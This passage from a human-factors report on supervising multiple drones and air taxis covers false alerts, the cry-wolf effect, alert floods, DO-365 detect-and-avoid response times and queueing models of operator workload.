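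Suppose a real danger arises once per 1,000 flight hours. The detector catches 99% of these dangers and gives 0.2 false alerts per flight hour, or one every five hours. Over 1,000 flight hours, it produces 0.99 real alerts and 200 false ones on average:

share of alerts that are real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 200) ≈ 0.5%

About one alert in 200 is real, even though the detector misses almost nothing and is usually silent. Raising its detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change that proportion. For half the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall 200-fold, to about one per 1,000 flight hours.

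A higher threshold can achieve part of that reduction, at a price. To see how large the price might be, assume that the detector judges each minute of flight separately and that its risk scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless minutes and one for dangerous minutes. The figures above then put the centres of the curves about five standard deviations apart, and moving the threshold gives these results:

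| False alerts per 1,000 flight hours | Dangers detected | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 1 in 200 |
| 20 | 95% | 1 in 22 |
| 2 | 85% | 3 in 10 |

The strictest setting gives a hundredth as many false alerts as the most sensitive one, which makes each alert far more believable, but it misses 15 dangers in 100 instead of one. An alert prevents an accident only if the supervisor acts on it. If a supervisor acts on every alert at the strictest setting but on fewer than 86% of the real ones at the most sensitive setting, the most sensitive setting averts fewer dangers.

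Adding aircraft increases false and real alerts in the same proportion, so the supervisor hears more alerts but the share that are real stays the same. With one aircraft, a false alert sounds every five hours and a real one about every 1,000 hours. With ten aircraft, a false alert sounds twice an hour and a real one about every 100 hours. Over eight-hour shifts, the supervisor would hear 16 false alerts per shift and a real one roughly every 12 or 13 shifts. With a hundred aircraft, there would be 20 false alerts an hour, and the supervisor would learn within a day that the alerts are nearly always wrong.

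Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the US air traffic control centres that handle en route traffic. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close to each other. The estimates rest partly on whether and when controllers responded, so some of the alerts counted as nuisances may be ones that controllers wrongly ignored.

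A system covering upper airspace in West Africa did much worse. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of the system's 315 short-term conflict alerts to be false. Those alerts came over 11 months, or about one a day. Controllers can therefore have good reason to distrust even an alert they seldom hear.

### Four ways that alerts do harm

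People often use "alert fatigue" for any trouble with too many alerts, but there are four separate effects:

| Effect | What happens | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | The supervisor interrupts other work to deal with each alert | More alerts per hour |
| Reflex acknowledgement | The supervisor presses the button without reading | Many alerts that look or sound alike |
| Delayed or withheld response | The supervisor finishes something else first, or ignores the alert | A low share of real alerts, especially when the supervisor is busy |
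| Flood | The supervisor cannot find the important alert among the others | One fault that triggers many messages |

Strictly speaking, only reflex acknowledgement and delayed response are alert fatigue. Lost time and alert floods would affect even a supervisor who believed every alert.

Checking false alerts takes little time in the example with ten aircraft. If each check takes ten seconds, two false alerts an hour take up 20 seconds. With a hundred aircraft, the checks take a little over three minutes an hour, which is still manageable, although they interrupt the supervisor 20 times. The supervisor would spend about 33 minutes checking false alerts for every real danger found. That time is worth spending to avoid a possible collision, so a supervisor with time to spare should check every alert.

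The supervisor decides on one alert at a time, often while doing something else. Skipping a check saves ten seconds and does no harm 199 times out of 200. A supervisor who skips checks will probably see nothing go wrong for weeks, so they can't learn from experience that the habit is dangerous.

Reducing the number of alerts does not necessarily make them more credible. If a designer halves both the real and the false alerts, the supervisor loses less time, but 199 out of 200 alerts are still false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that controllers may also disregard other alarms that sound the same as frequent false conflict alerts.

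### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, as when a supervisor turns to the aircraft at once. Reliance is assuming that nothing is wrong when no alert sounds, which lets the supervisor give other work full attention.

In theory, many false alerts should make operators slower to respond to alerts, but give them no reason to doubt that all is well when no alert sounds. After misses, operators should still trust the alerts they get, but keep checking the instruments in between. A designer setting the alert threshold would therefore be choosing between slower responses to alerts and more time spent checking instruments.

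The loss of compliance after false alarms is known as the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz popularised the term in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off and then threatened them again. Their bodies reacted less strongly to the second threat. This shows that a false alarm can weaken fear, but the volunteers had no other task to do, so it gives little idea of how a supervisor's performance would change.

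Wickens and colleagues studied a task closer to the supervisor's job. They had 39 student pilots each fly a simulated drone along a route, find and inspect targets through its camera, and watch a set of gauges for failures in the drone's systems. Each pilot faced ten failures. One group watched the gauges without help. The other three groups had an aid that sounded an alert when it detected a failure. For one group the aid was perfect. For another it gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and for the last it missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots which kind of error to expect, but not how often.

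While the pilots were simply following the route, all four groups caught every failure. The differences appeared when a failure coincided with a target inspection:

| Aid | Failures detected | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 seconds |

Pilots who were busy and had heard a few false alarms did far worse than pilots with no aid at all. Eye tracking helps explain the delay. After an alert, pilots with the perfect aid looked at the gauges within 4.5 seconds on average. Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds, and then spent about 7.5 seconds more than the other group checking that the failure was real. By then, much of the 30 seconds allowed for each failure had passed.

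Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures behaved as the theory predicts. They looked at the gauges within four seconds of an alert, but they also spent 19% of their viewing time on the gauges during quiet periods, compared with 6% for pilots with the perfect aid. They also found fewer targets (61% compared with 82%), but the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

False alarms also damaged reliance on the aid. Pilots who had them spent 11% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no aid, so the aid did little to free them from watching the gauges, which was its purpose.

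Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this more thoroughly with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Over 80 half-minute trials, one group's aid gave 40 real alerts and 32 false ones, and missed none. These students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they evidently kept checking it, because their average tracking error before any alert was 243, compared with 98 to 131 for students with a perfect aid or none.

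Students whose aid sometimes gave false alerts took 1.7 seconds to respond to a real one, compared with 0.4 seconds with a perfect aid and 0.9 seconds for students who had to notice the failure without an aid. They accepted 93% of the real alerts, but also 35% of the false ones. They may have accepted some of the false alerts by reflex, although a student who misread the gauge would also have accepted them.

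Another group had an aid that missed 32 failures but never gave a false alarm. Those students responded to its alerts as quickly as students with a perfect aid, and overall they distinguished failures from normal readings better than the false-alarm group did. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses. A false alarm interrupts them and soon proves wrong, while a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms may lead them to distrust the whole aid.

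Distrust of one aid may also spread to another. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave 36 participants in a simulated drone task two gauges, each with an aid, and set the aids to different levels of reliability. The data suggest that people do not evaluate each aid separately. If supervisors behave the same way, a battery alert that is usually wrong could slow their response to a traffic alert that is usually right.

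These experiments show that false alarms can make an aid worse than no aid, but they do not show how large the effect would be in a control room. The participants were students, the sessions were short, and each pilot in the first experiment met only a few failures while busy. In both experiments, more than half of the alerts were real, even from the aids prone to false alarms. A supervisor who hears 200 false alerts for each real one, as in the worked example, has much more reason to doubt them. On the other hand, professionals have training and a licence to protect. None of these experiments made people wait a hundred hours for a real alert, so the combined effect of these differences is unknown.

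### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon examined how unreliable an aid can be before it does more harm than good. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with and without an aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, and fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

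That number is less certain than it looks. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA, which wanted to know whether a conflict-prediction tool was accurate enough to put on controllers' main radar display. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, whereas Wickens and Dixon had recorded only whether it was statistically significant. Their estimated effect crossed zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

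The estimate also depends on very few studies. An aid made performance worse in only two of the 12, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies, there would be no crossing point.

In one of the two studies, Dixon and Wickens's *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems. Aids with 64% reliability lowered performance on all four measures that Rein and colleagues took from the study, two of them significantly. An aid with 80% reliability should have helped if 70% were a general limit, but it brought no benefit, and both results were slightly negative.

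In the 34 comparisons, aids did harm only on tasks that participants treated as secondary while busy with something else, and this pattern may matter more than the average. When the task with the aid was the only one, even poor aids helped. In one study of visual search, only 23% of the alerts were real, yet students still did much better with them than without. They had time to check each alert, so false ones did little harm. A supervisor dealing with a diverted drone while another alert sounds is closer to the busy participants.

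Reliability in these studies is also a misleading measure for rare dangers. It is the proportion of all situations that the aid judges correctly, including the ones in which it correctly stays silent:

reliability = (real alerts + correct silences) / all situations

If each minute of flight in the worked example counts as one situation, the detector makes about 200 mistakes in 60,000 minutes, so its reliability is 99.7%. That is well above the 70% limit, even though 199 in 200 of its alerts are false. If the calculation leaves out the minutes when the detector was correctly silent, its reliability is 0.5%.

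Rein and colleagues had this difficulty with the FAA's conflict-prediction tool. Engineers had tested it on about 17,000 pairs of simulated aircraft, including pairs up to 25 nautical miles apart. The tool's reliability was above the range of uncertainty around 65% when the analysts counted harmless pairs that correctly triggered no alert, and below that range when they didn't. They concluded that controllers would have to say which cases of no alert were informative. They also looked for a limit based on the share of alerts that were real, which a supervisor experiences directly, but found no reliable relationship between that share and performance.

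The 70% estimate is better evidence that aids can do harm, particularly when their users are busy, than it is for any particular limit. A drone company therefore cannot show its alerts are good enough by quoting a reliability above 70%.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in real operations. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long that took and whether the aircraft lost the required separation.

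Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. The researchers found no link between a facility's rate of false alerts and how often its controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Such a link would be expected if false alerts made controllers complacent. They also found no link between false alerts and losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

That last finding probably explains most of the difference from the laboratory. A controller watches the radar continuously and often already knows about a conflict, so the alert is a backup. The student pilots were looking at a camera picture and depended on their alert to learn of a failure, so when they doubted it, they found out late.

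Controllers can also see why an alert is wrong. A conflict alert projects each aircraft forward for two to three minutes at its current speed and heading. If a controller has just told a climbing aircraft to level off below another, the alert may sound because the software does not take the instruction into account. The controller can dismiss it without concluding that the system is broken. And because about half the alerts were true, controllers regularly saw alerts that were worth heeding.

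Experiments suggest that operators ignore fewer alarms when they can check the underlying information, but that this benefit shrinks under high workload. In 2014, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues had participants run a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the plant's readings, they ignored many alarms if few were real. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when the second task became more demanding.

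The study of controllers compared only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts, so it could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect. It also does not show that false alerts are harmless in other ways, since controllers may respond to every true alert and still lose time to false ones. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) recommended changes to both the algorithms and the presentation of US controllers' alerts to make controllers more effective and the system safer.

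Whether a drone supervisor is more like a controller or a student pilot depends on the kind of alert. The Wing pilots mostly watched crewed traffic, so they might often have noticed an approaching helicopter before an alert sounded, as a controller would. They would usually not know about a faulty drone until an alert sounded, so in that case they would be more like the student pilots. They would also be less likely to recognise a false alert of this kind at a glance.

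### What alerts add

The laboratory results do not justify removing alerts, because a perfect aid cut the student pilots' response time by more than half when they were busy. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer experiment at Aalborg University in Denmark that measured what novices gain from warnings when they supervise several robots.

The researchers analysed results from 21 people, mostly students, who watched simulated robots follow planned paths across a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to stray. If the participant did not redirect it within six seconds, it either returned to its path on its own or stopped completely. Each person did the task four times, for two and a half minutes each time. They supervised three robots in two of the runs and six in the other two. In one run with each number of robots, a warning symbol appeared beside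 a straying robot's name in a list. In the other, participants had to spot the deviation on the map.

Warnings helped more with six robots, when participants had more of the map to watch, than with three. With six robots, the median number that stopped completely was two without warnings and zero with them, and participants redirected straying robots about two seconds sooner when warned. With three robots, the warnings saved about one second and made no reliable difference to the number that stopped.

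The warnings also changed where people looked. In interviews, more than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they watched the list to find out which robots needed help and used the map mainly to put robots back on course. Some said they lost their overview of the other robots. Bahodi and colleagues did not test situation awareness separately, so this evidence is self-reported. Still, it is what we would expect if people relied on the warnings, because someone who trusts the list has little reason to watch the map.

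That was efficient for this task because every problem produced a warning, but it would be a bad choice in an operation where some problems don't. The Wing pilots had no alert for the simulated rise in wind and often noticed it late. A good alert list could make such delays more likely by giving supervisors less reason to look at anything else.

The experiment is also relevant to nuisance alerts, because all the warnings were correct but some of the robots would have returned to their paths without help. Seventeen of the 21 participants said they tried to redirect straying robots themselves instead of waiting to see if they recovered. They could not predict which ones would recover, so they treated every warning as a task. An aircraft that reports a problem it is about to solve on its own may create the same unnecessary work. With six robots and no warnings, participants let more robots recover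 by themselves, partly because they were too slow to intervene first.

None of the warnings were false, and the session lasted less than an hour, so participants had little opportunity to develop alert fatigue. The results show that accurate alerts help people who are new to the job, but not how much of that benefit would remain after months of mostly false alerts.

### Alert floods and industrial limits

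The calculations so far assume that alerts arrive independently, but a shared fault can trigger many at once. Suppose a mobile network fails while a supervisor has ten drones in the air. Each drone reports that it has lost its link, that it has started a contingency mode, that it has picked a landing site and that its delivery is cancelled. The supervisor gets 40 accurate messages in a few seconds.

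If one drone also has a failing battery and needs a shorter route to the ground, its alert could be anywhere in the list. A supervisor who spends five seconds on each message will take about 100 seconds on average to reach it, however willing they are to respond. To shorten that delay, the software has to recognise that the 40 messages have one cause, or at least put the battery alert first. Better sensors would not help, because none of the messages is an error.

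Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with floods of alarms for decades. In 1994, an explosion injured 26 people at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, about 25 a minute.

Two documents now set targets in the process industries for how many alarms one operator should receive. EEMUA 191 comes from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. A long-term average of about one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and about two is the maximum manageable rate under ISA-18.2. ISA-18.2 defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in that state.

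Applied to the worked example, these averages would permit quite large fleets:

| Aircraft | Alerts per hour | Compared with the industrial averages | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Well within the target | 1 in 200 |
| 30 | 6 | At the target | 1 in 200 |
| 60 | 12 | At the manageable limit | 1 in 200 |
| 100 | 20 | Above the limit | 1 in 200 |

Limiting the number of alerts guards against lost time and floods of alerts, but the cry-wolf effect depends on how many of the alerts are real. A company with 30 aircraft could meet the target and still have alerts that supervisors have good reason to disbelieve. The West African conflict alerts would meet it even more easily, at about one a day.

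The industrial documents address credibility by limiting what counts as an alarm. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response from the operator, so a signal that needs no response should not be an alarm. Plant engineers review each alarm and remove or adjust those that fail this test. A drone company could do the same with battery and sensor alerts.

The test works less well for traffic. Removing UPS Flight Forward's yellow caution, for example, would cut nuisance alerts but leave operators less time to prepare for a red warning. Designers have to balance the two when they set the timing of detect-and-avoid alerts. Traffic alerts also depend on nearby aircraft. Engineers can tune a pump alarm to the pump, but the same drone may produce very different numbers of alerts over farmland and next to a busy heliport.

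The ten-minute averages do not apply to urgent alerts. A plant operator often has minutes to correct a rising temperature, but a drone supervisor may have only about 12 seconds to respond to a light aeroplane. Two red warnings for different drones within those 12 seconds may be more than one person can handle, yet if they are the only alerts in an hour, the average is far below any industrial limit. For urgent alerts, a company would need to know how often two arrive so close together that the supervisor cannot deal with one before the other becomes critical.

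## How long the operator takes to respond

Even a supervisor who trusts every alert needs time to act on one. A supervisor of several aircraft spends part of that time finishing other tasks and working out what the aircraft in trouble was doing.

### The parts of a response

Suppose one supervisor is watching three air taxis and another aircraft turns towards one of them. The response has seven parts:

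| Part | What happens | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The supervisor hears or sees the alert | Other work, or distrust of the alert |
| Regaining awareness | The supervisor finds the right air taxi and takes in its route and the traffic around it | More aircraft, or a display that shows one at a time |
| Deciding | The supervisor chooses a turn, a climb or another manoeuvre | A second hazard that rules out the obvious choice |
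| Coordinating | The supervisor calls the controller, hears the answer and repeats it back | A busy radio frequency |
| Entering the command | The supervisor sets the new heading or altitude and sends it | A slow or cluttered interface |
| Link delay | The command travels to the aircraft | A satellite link or a weak signal |
| Manoeuvre | The aircraft moves far enough to be safe | A slow rate of turn or climb |

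The link delay is usually the shortest part of the response time. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command and its confirmation take about half a second to travel the distance, plus any delay the equipment adds. The manoeuvre can take much longer. A large drone that climbs at 1,000 feet per minute needs 27 seconds to gain 450 feet.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measure the same delays by how long a vehicle waits for its operator. A vehicle waits while the operator gets reoriented and deals with it, while the operator is busy with other vehicles, and when the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help. The basic fan-out formula leaves out the last two kinds of waiting. In a related experiment on scheduling several drones, lost situation awareness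 accounted for most of the waiting.

### Alert levels and lead times

Detect and avoid is the best place to measure response times, because a standard fixes both the timing of the alerts and the separation that the pilot has to keep. The standard is DO-365, from RTCA, a US organisation that develops technical standards for aviation. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-UAS HITL*, list the alerts in its first phase:

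| Alert | Spoken words | Time left before the aircraft are no longer well clear | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | "Traffic, monitor" | None set | Watch the other aircraft |
| Corrective (yellow) | "Traffic, avoid" | 55 seconds | Get the controller's approval, then manoeuvre |
| Warning (red) | "Traffic, maneuver now", twice | 25 seconds | Manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards |

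The "well clear" margin is larger here than in UPS Flight Forward's small-drone operation. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when they are within 450 feet vertically, on course to pass within 0.66 nautical miles (about 4,000 feet) horizontally, and about 35 seconds or less from their closest approach. A yellow alert therefore comes about a minute and a half before the closest approach, and a red one about a minute before. A pilot who responds too late to stay well clear may still avoid a collision.

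A threat that develops slowly triggers the yellow alert first and the red one 30 seconds later. If the other aircraft turns suddenly, the first alert may be red. The first phase of the standard assumed that each pilot would fly no more than one aircraft, so NASA studied whether the same alerts would work for a pilot flying several.

### NASA's test with one, three and five aircraft

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues report results for 15 active-duty drone pilots, who averaged about 1,700 hours flying uncrewed aircraft. Each pilot flew three 40-minute sessions in simulated Californian airspace: one with a single large drone, one with three and one with five. The order varied between pilots, which avoided the practice problem in the Wing study.

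The pilots had many other tasks. They sent drones to circle over areas of interest for four or five minutes each, timed each visit with an on-screen stopwatch, completed checklists and answered chat messages. Twice per session, they had to send a drone with a camera to an urgent task. They also had to talk to air traffic control whenever they moved a drone to a new area or away from traffic.

Each session had six conflicts in which the aircraft would not have stayed well clear if the pilot had done nothing. Four began with a yellow alert and two with a red one. The map showed alert symbols for only one of the pilot's drones at a time. When another drone was in danger, the pilot heard the spoken alert and saw a banner in that drone's status box, but had to click on it to see the drone's traffic and controls. Once in each session with several drones, two yellow alerts sounded together, one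 for the drone on the map and one for another drone.

The researchers timed each response from the start of the alert until the pilot sent the first avoiding command. These are the averages in seconds:

| Situation | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat, to the drone on the map | 12.7 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| One threat, to another drone | – | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| Two threats, response for the drone on the map | – | 17.2 | 17.0 |
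| Two threats, response for the other drone | – | 30.5 | 28.1 |

The number of drones did not affect how long pilots took to respond to a single threat to the drone on the map. They took two or three seconds longer when the threat was to another drone. Rorie and colleagues also report the time to the pilots' initial response, which with five drones was 6.1 seconds for the drone on the map and 9.3 seconds for another. This difference is about as large as the difference in total times, so the pilots were slower at the start, while finding and selecting the right drone, and then worked as fast as usual.

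The colour of the alert affected response time more. Across all sessions, pilots took 18.3 seconds to respond to conflicts that began with a yellow alert and 10.0 seconds to those that began with a red one. The radio call probably explains part of the difference, since pilots were supposed to talk to the controller before manoeuvring for a yellow alert but after manoeuvring for a red one. Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, later timed the calls from this test at about eight seconds each, close to the gap between the two colours. The pilots also knew that a yellow alert gave them more time, so the call may not explain the whole gap.

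Two simultaneous alerts caused by far the longest delay. Pilots usually finished dealing with the drone on the map before they turned to the other one, and they took about 30 seconds to respond to the second. By then a yellow alert is due to turn red. Monk and colleagues report that some pilots did not know about the second threat until the red alert sounded, so the standard's two-stage design gave them another chance to notice it. If both threats had begun with a red alert, a 30-second response would have been too late to keep the second drone well clear.

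Something similar may have happened to Wing's pilots. According to Aptima's summary of a talk by Julie Adams, their workload stayed low when they met two crewed aircraft at once, but their situation awareness fell. A low workload score therefore does not guarantee that a supervisor is keeping track of both aircraft.

### How far the NASA result goes

The pilots kept their drones well clear in all but three of 265 conflicts. None of the failures occurred when a pilot flew a single drone, one occurred with three drones, and two occurred with five. Two happened because the pilot returned to the original route too soon. Only one, with five drones, came from a slow response. Monk and colleagues conclude that the alerts worked "remarkably well" for several drones, and note that response times with five were nearly identical to those in earlier NASA research with one.

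That is encouraging, but three losses are too few to compare the fleet sizes. Zero losses in 86 conflicts is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Each session with several drones also had only one pair of simultaneous alerts, so the most dangerous case has the fewest observations.

The researchers excluded a sixteenth pilot from the results because that pilot's response times and losses of separation were extreme. This makes the averages more representative of the other 15, but it leaves out the kind of person a safety analysis most needs to include. A company with 200 supervisors will also have some who respond slowly, and all of them will perform poorly on some days.

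The pilots were also unusually ready to respond, because they met a real conflict about every seven minutes in 40-minute sessions. A supervisor who last saw a real conflict two weeks ago would probably take longer, especially after many false alerts.

Work that no alert prompted suffered much more as the fleet grew:

| Average delay | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before sending a drone back to its route after a conflict | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
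| Time a drone kept circling after its visit should have ended | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time to answer a chat message | 44 s | 69 s | 81 s |

The chat times come from ten of the pilots. Screen recordings showed that drones returned to their routes late because pilots switched to another drone while the first was turning away. No sound signaled the end of the conflict, so pilots had to remember to go back to the first drone. With five drones, they let each one circle for an average of more than three minutes too long.

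Pilots kept up with the spoken alerts by giving less attention to everything else, so they would probably have been slow to notice a problem that triggered no alert. They rated three drones as about the most they could comfortably manage, and one described five as "definitely the workload max".

### Why waiting grows so quickly

When two alerts came together, the second had to wait for the first. Any other task that occupies the supervisor can cause the same delay. In NASA Langley's simulations of multi-aircraft supervision, operators could focus on only one issue at a time, according to Aerospace America. Queueing models with a single server can therefore estimate how long each aircraft waits for the supervisor.

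Suppose each aircraft needs attention every 20 minutes and each task takes two minutes. Five aircraft then create ten minutes of work in every 20, so the supervisor is busy half the time. The simplest queueing model gives:

mean wait = task time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

With five aircraft, the supervisor is busy 50% of the time and the mean wait is 2 × 0.5 / 0.5, or two minutes. With eight, the supervisor is busy 80% of the time and the mean wait is 2 × 0.8 / 0.2, or eight minutes. Increasing the fleet by 60% therefore quadruples the mean wait.

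Tasks arrive unevenly, so they sometimes pile up. A supervisor who is busy half the time can clear a small backlog in the next quiet spell. For one who is busy 80% of the time, quiet spells are short, and the next task often arrives before the backlog is cleared.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that the supervisor takes tasks in the order they arrive and loses no time between them. It also assumes that tasks vary widely in length, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every task took exactly two minutes, the waits would halve to one minute and four minutes.

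The formula also treats requests as if they came from an endless supply of aircraft, so that a long queue does nothing to slow new arrivals. A small fixed fleet behaves better. An aircraft that is already waiting for help does not join the queue a second time, so the more aircraft are waiting, the fewer are left to make new requests. If each aircraft makes its next request an average of 20 minutes after the supervisor finishes with it, the two versions compare as follows:

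| Aircraft | Mean wait, simple formula | Mean wait, fixed fleet | Busy time, fixed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 27% |
| 5 | 2 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 44% |
| 8 | 8 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 66% |
| 10 | Grows without limit | 3.5 minutes | 79% |

The fixed-fleet figures are more realistic for a single supervisor, but they would be too low if several aircraft needed help at once because of a shared cause, such as a storm.

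Even these shorter waits are long compared with the time that a traffic alert allows. With a fixed fleet of five, about a quarter of requests would wait more than 55 seconds. An urgent alert should go to the front of the queue, but if the supervisor finishes the current task first, an alert that arrives mid-task still waits two minutes on average. That is as long as the average task, because alerts are more likely to arrive during long tasks. The supervisor has to drop the current task to answer an urgent alert promptly.

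### NASA's queueing study of radio calls

In 2025, Saephan and Sadler applied the same model to one part of an air-taxi supervisor's job, talking to controllers. They used recordings from an earlier simulation in which 12 licensed pilots each supervised four or 12 air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. For each northbound flight, the pilot had to make seven radio calls to four airport or vertiport towers, asking for permission to depart, cross controlled airspace and land, and reporting when the aircraft left each zone.

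The researchers timed 1,075 exchanges, from the moment the pilot pressed the button to talk until the end of the exchange. The average was between 14 and 15 seconds with four aircraft and a little under 14 with 12. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for every fleet size from four to 12. The results were:

| Air taxis | Time spent on calls | Mean wait before a call | Longest queue, on average |
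|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the fleet from four aircraft to 12 nearly tripled the time the supervisor spent on calls but made the wait for a response almost ten times as long. In one simulated period with 12 aircraft, the supervisor talked without a break for eleven and a half minutes, compared with a longest stretch of 59 seconds in an example with four.

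The mean waits are probably too high for the operation the researchers simulated. They gave every call the same length but calculated the waits with a formula for calls of widely varying length, which roughly doubles the waits. The formula also ignores the limited size of the fleet.

Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. For example, the model allows no time to switch from one aircraft to the next, which Saephan and Sadler call unrealistic. NASA's detect-and-avoid pilots lost two or three seconds each time they switched. Adding three seconds to each call would raise the operator's busy time from 68% to about 82% with ten air taxis, and from 80% to about 98% with 12. At 98%, even a small disturbance causes a long queue.

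Radio calls were also the only work in the model, which left out weather, traffic alerts, faults and passenger demands. Supervising ten air taxis therefore looks feasible only if all of that work fits into the remaining third of the supervisor's time.

The pilots in the original simulation found it very hard to handle 12 aircraft. Their workload ratings were near the top of the scale, and they commonly used the wrong call sign or frequency, though they also did this with four aircraft. Sending messages as text, or mixing text and speech, did not reduce workload significantly. Pilots responded much faster by voice but also made the most errors that way.

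A 30-second wait matters more for some calls than for others. A late report that an aircraft has left a zone inconveniences the controller, but a late request to cross the next zone could leave the aircraft at the boundary without permission. The aircraft would then have to hold or turn, giving the supervisor another task.

### The 70% rule

Researchers often use a rule of thumb that an operator's performance drops once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. By that rule, eight aircraft are too many in the simple two-minute example, and so are 11 or 12 air taxis in the 2025 study.

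Saephan and Sadler trace the rule to William Rouse's 1980 book on models of human-machine interaction and David Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, instead cite a 2007 experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain. Cummings and Guerlain asked US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles per person. Performance was significantly worse with 16, when participants were busy more than about 70% of the time.

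This is better evidence that people need spare time than for any exact limit. The missile experiment compared only three fleet sizes, so it could show that performance fell somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles, but not exactly where. Redirecting missiles is also a continuous planning task that has little resemblance to watching delivery drones.

Queueing theory supports leaving operators some slack, but it gives no particular reason to set the limit at 70% either. In the simple formula, the mean wait is the length of one average task when the operator is busy 50% of the time, 2.3 tasks at 70%, four at 80% and nine at 90%. How busy an operator can be depends on how long an aircraft can safely wait. If it can wait ten minutes, 80% may be acceptable, but an operator who has to answer traffic alerts within seconds may need to be idle most of the time or free to drop other work.

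Busy time is also hard to measure. Software can record how long a supervisor spends on calls and commands, but much of the job is looking and thinking. Wing's pilots used the mouse about 200 times in an hour while supervising 76 drones. Counting only those actions would make them look almost idle, while counting every minute spent watching the traffic map would make them look nearly 100% busy. Two companies could therefore both claim to meet the 70% rule while measuring busy time very differently.

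Saephan and Sadler doubt that the old limits apply to supervisors of many highly automated aircraft. They suggest that the right range may depend on the operation, and that a long stretch without a break could lead to errors even when the average busy time is acceptable.

### What an interruption costs

A supervisor who drops a task for an urgent alert answers the alert sooner but has to resume the task later. In the meantime, their memory of the other aircraft fades. People also tend to miss changes that happen while they are looking elsewhere (change blindness). For example, a supervisor may return to the map after a 40-second radio call and not notice that one aircraft has begun to descend.

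Chancey and Politowicz designed a NASA experiment called DRACO (Distracted Remote-operators in Autonomous Concepts of Operation) to measure this effect. Participants with experience as pilots or drone operators watch recordings of two or four automated air taxis. At intervals they must switch to a memory task, in which a mark appears in different places and they judge whether each position matches the one three steps earlier. The task stands in for a radio call or a fault on another aircraft, and it uses the same kind of memory as tracking positions on a map.

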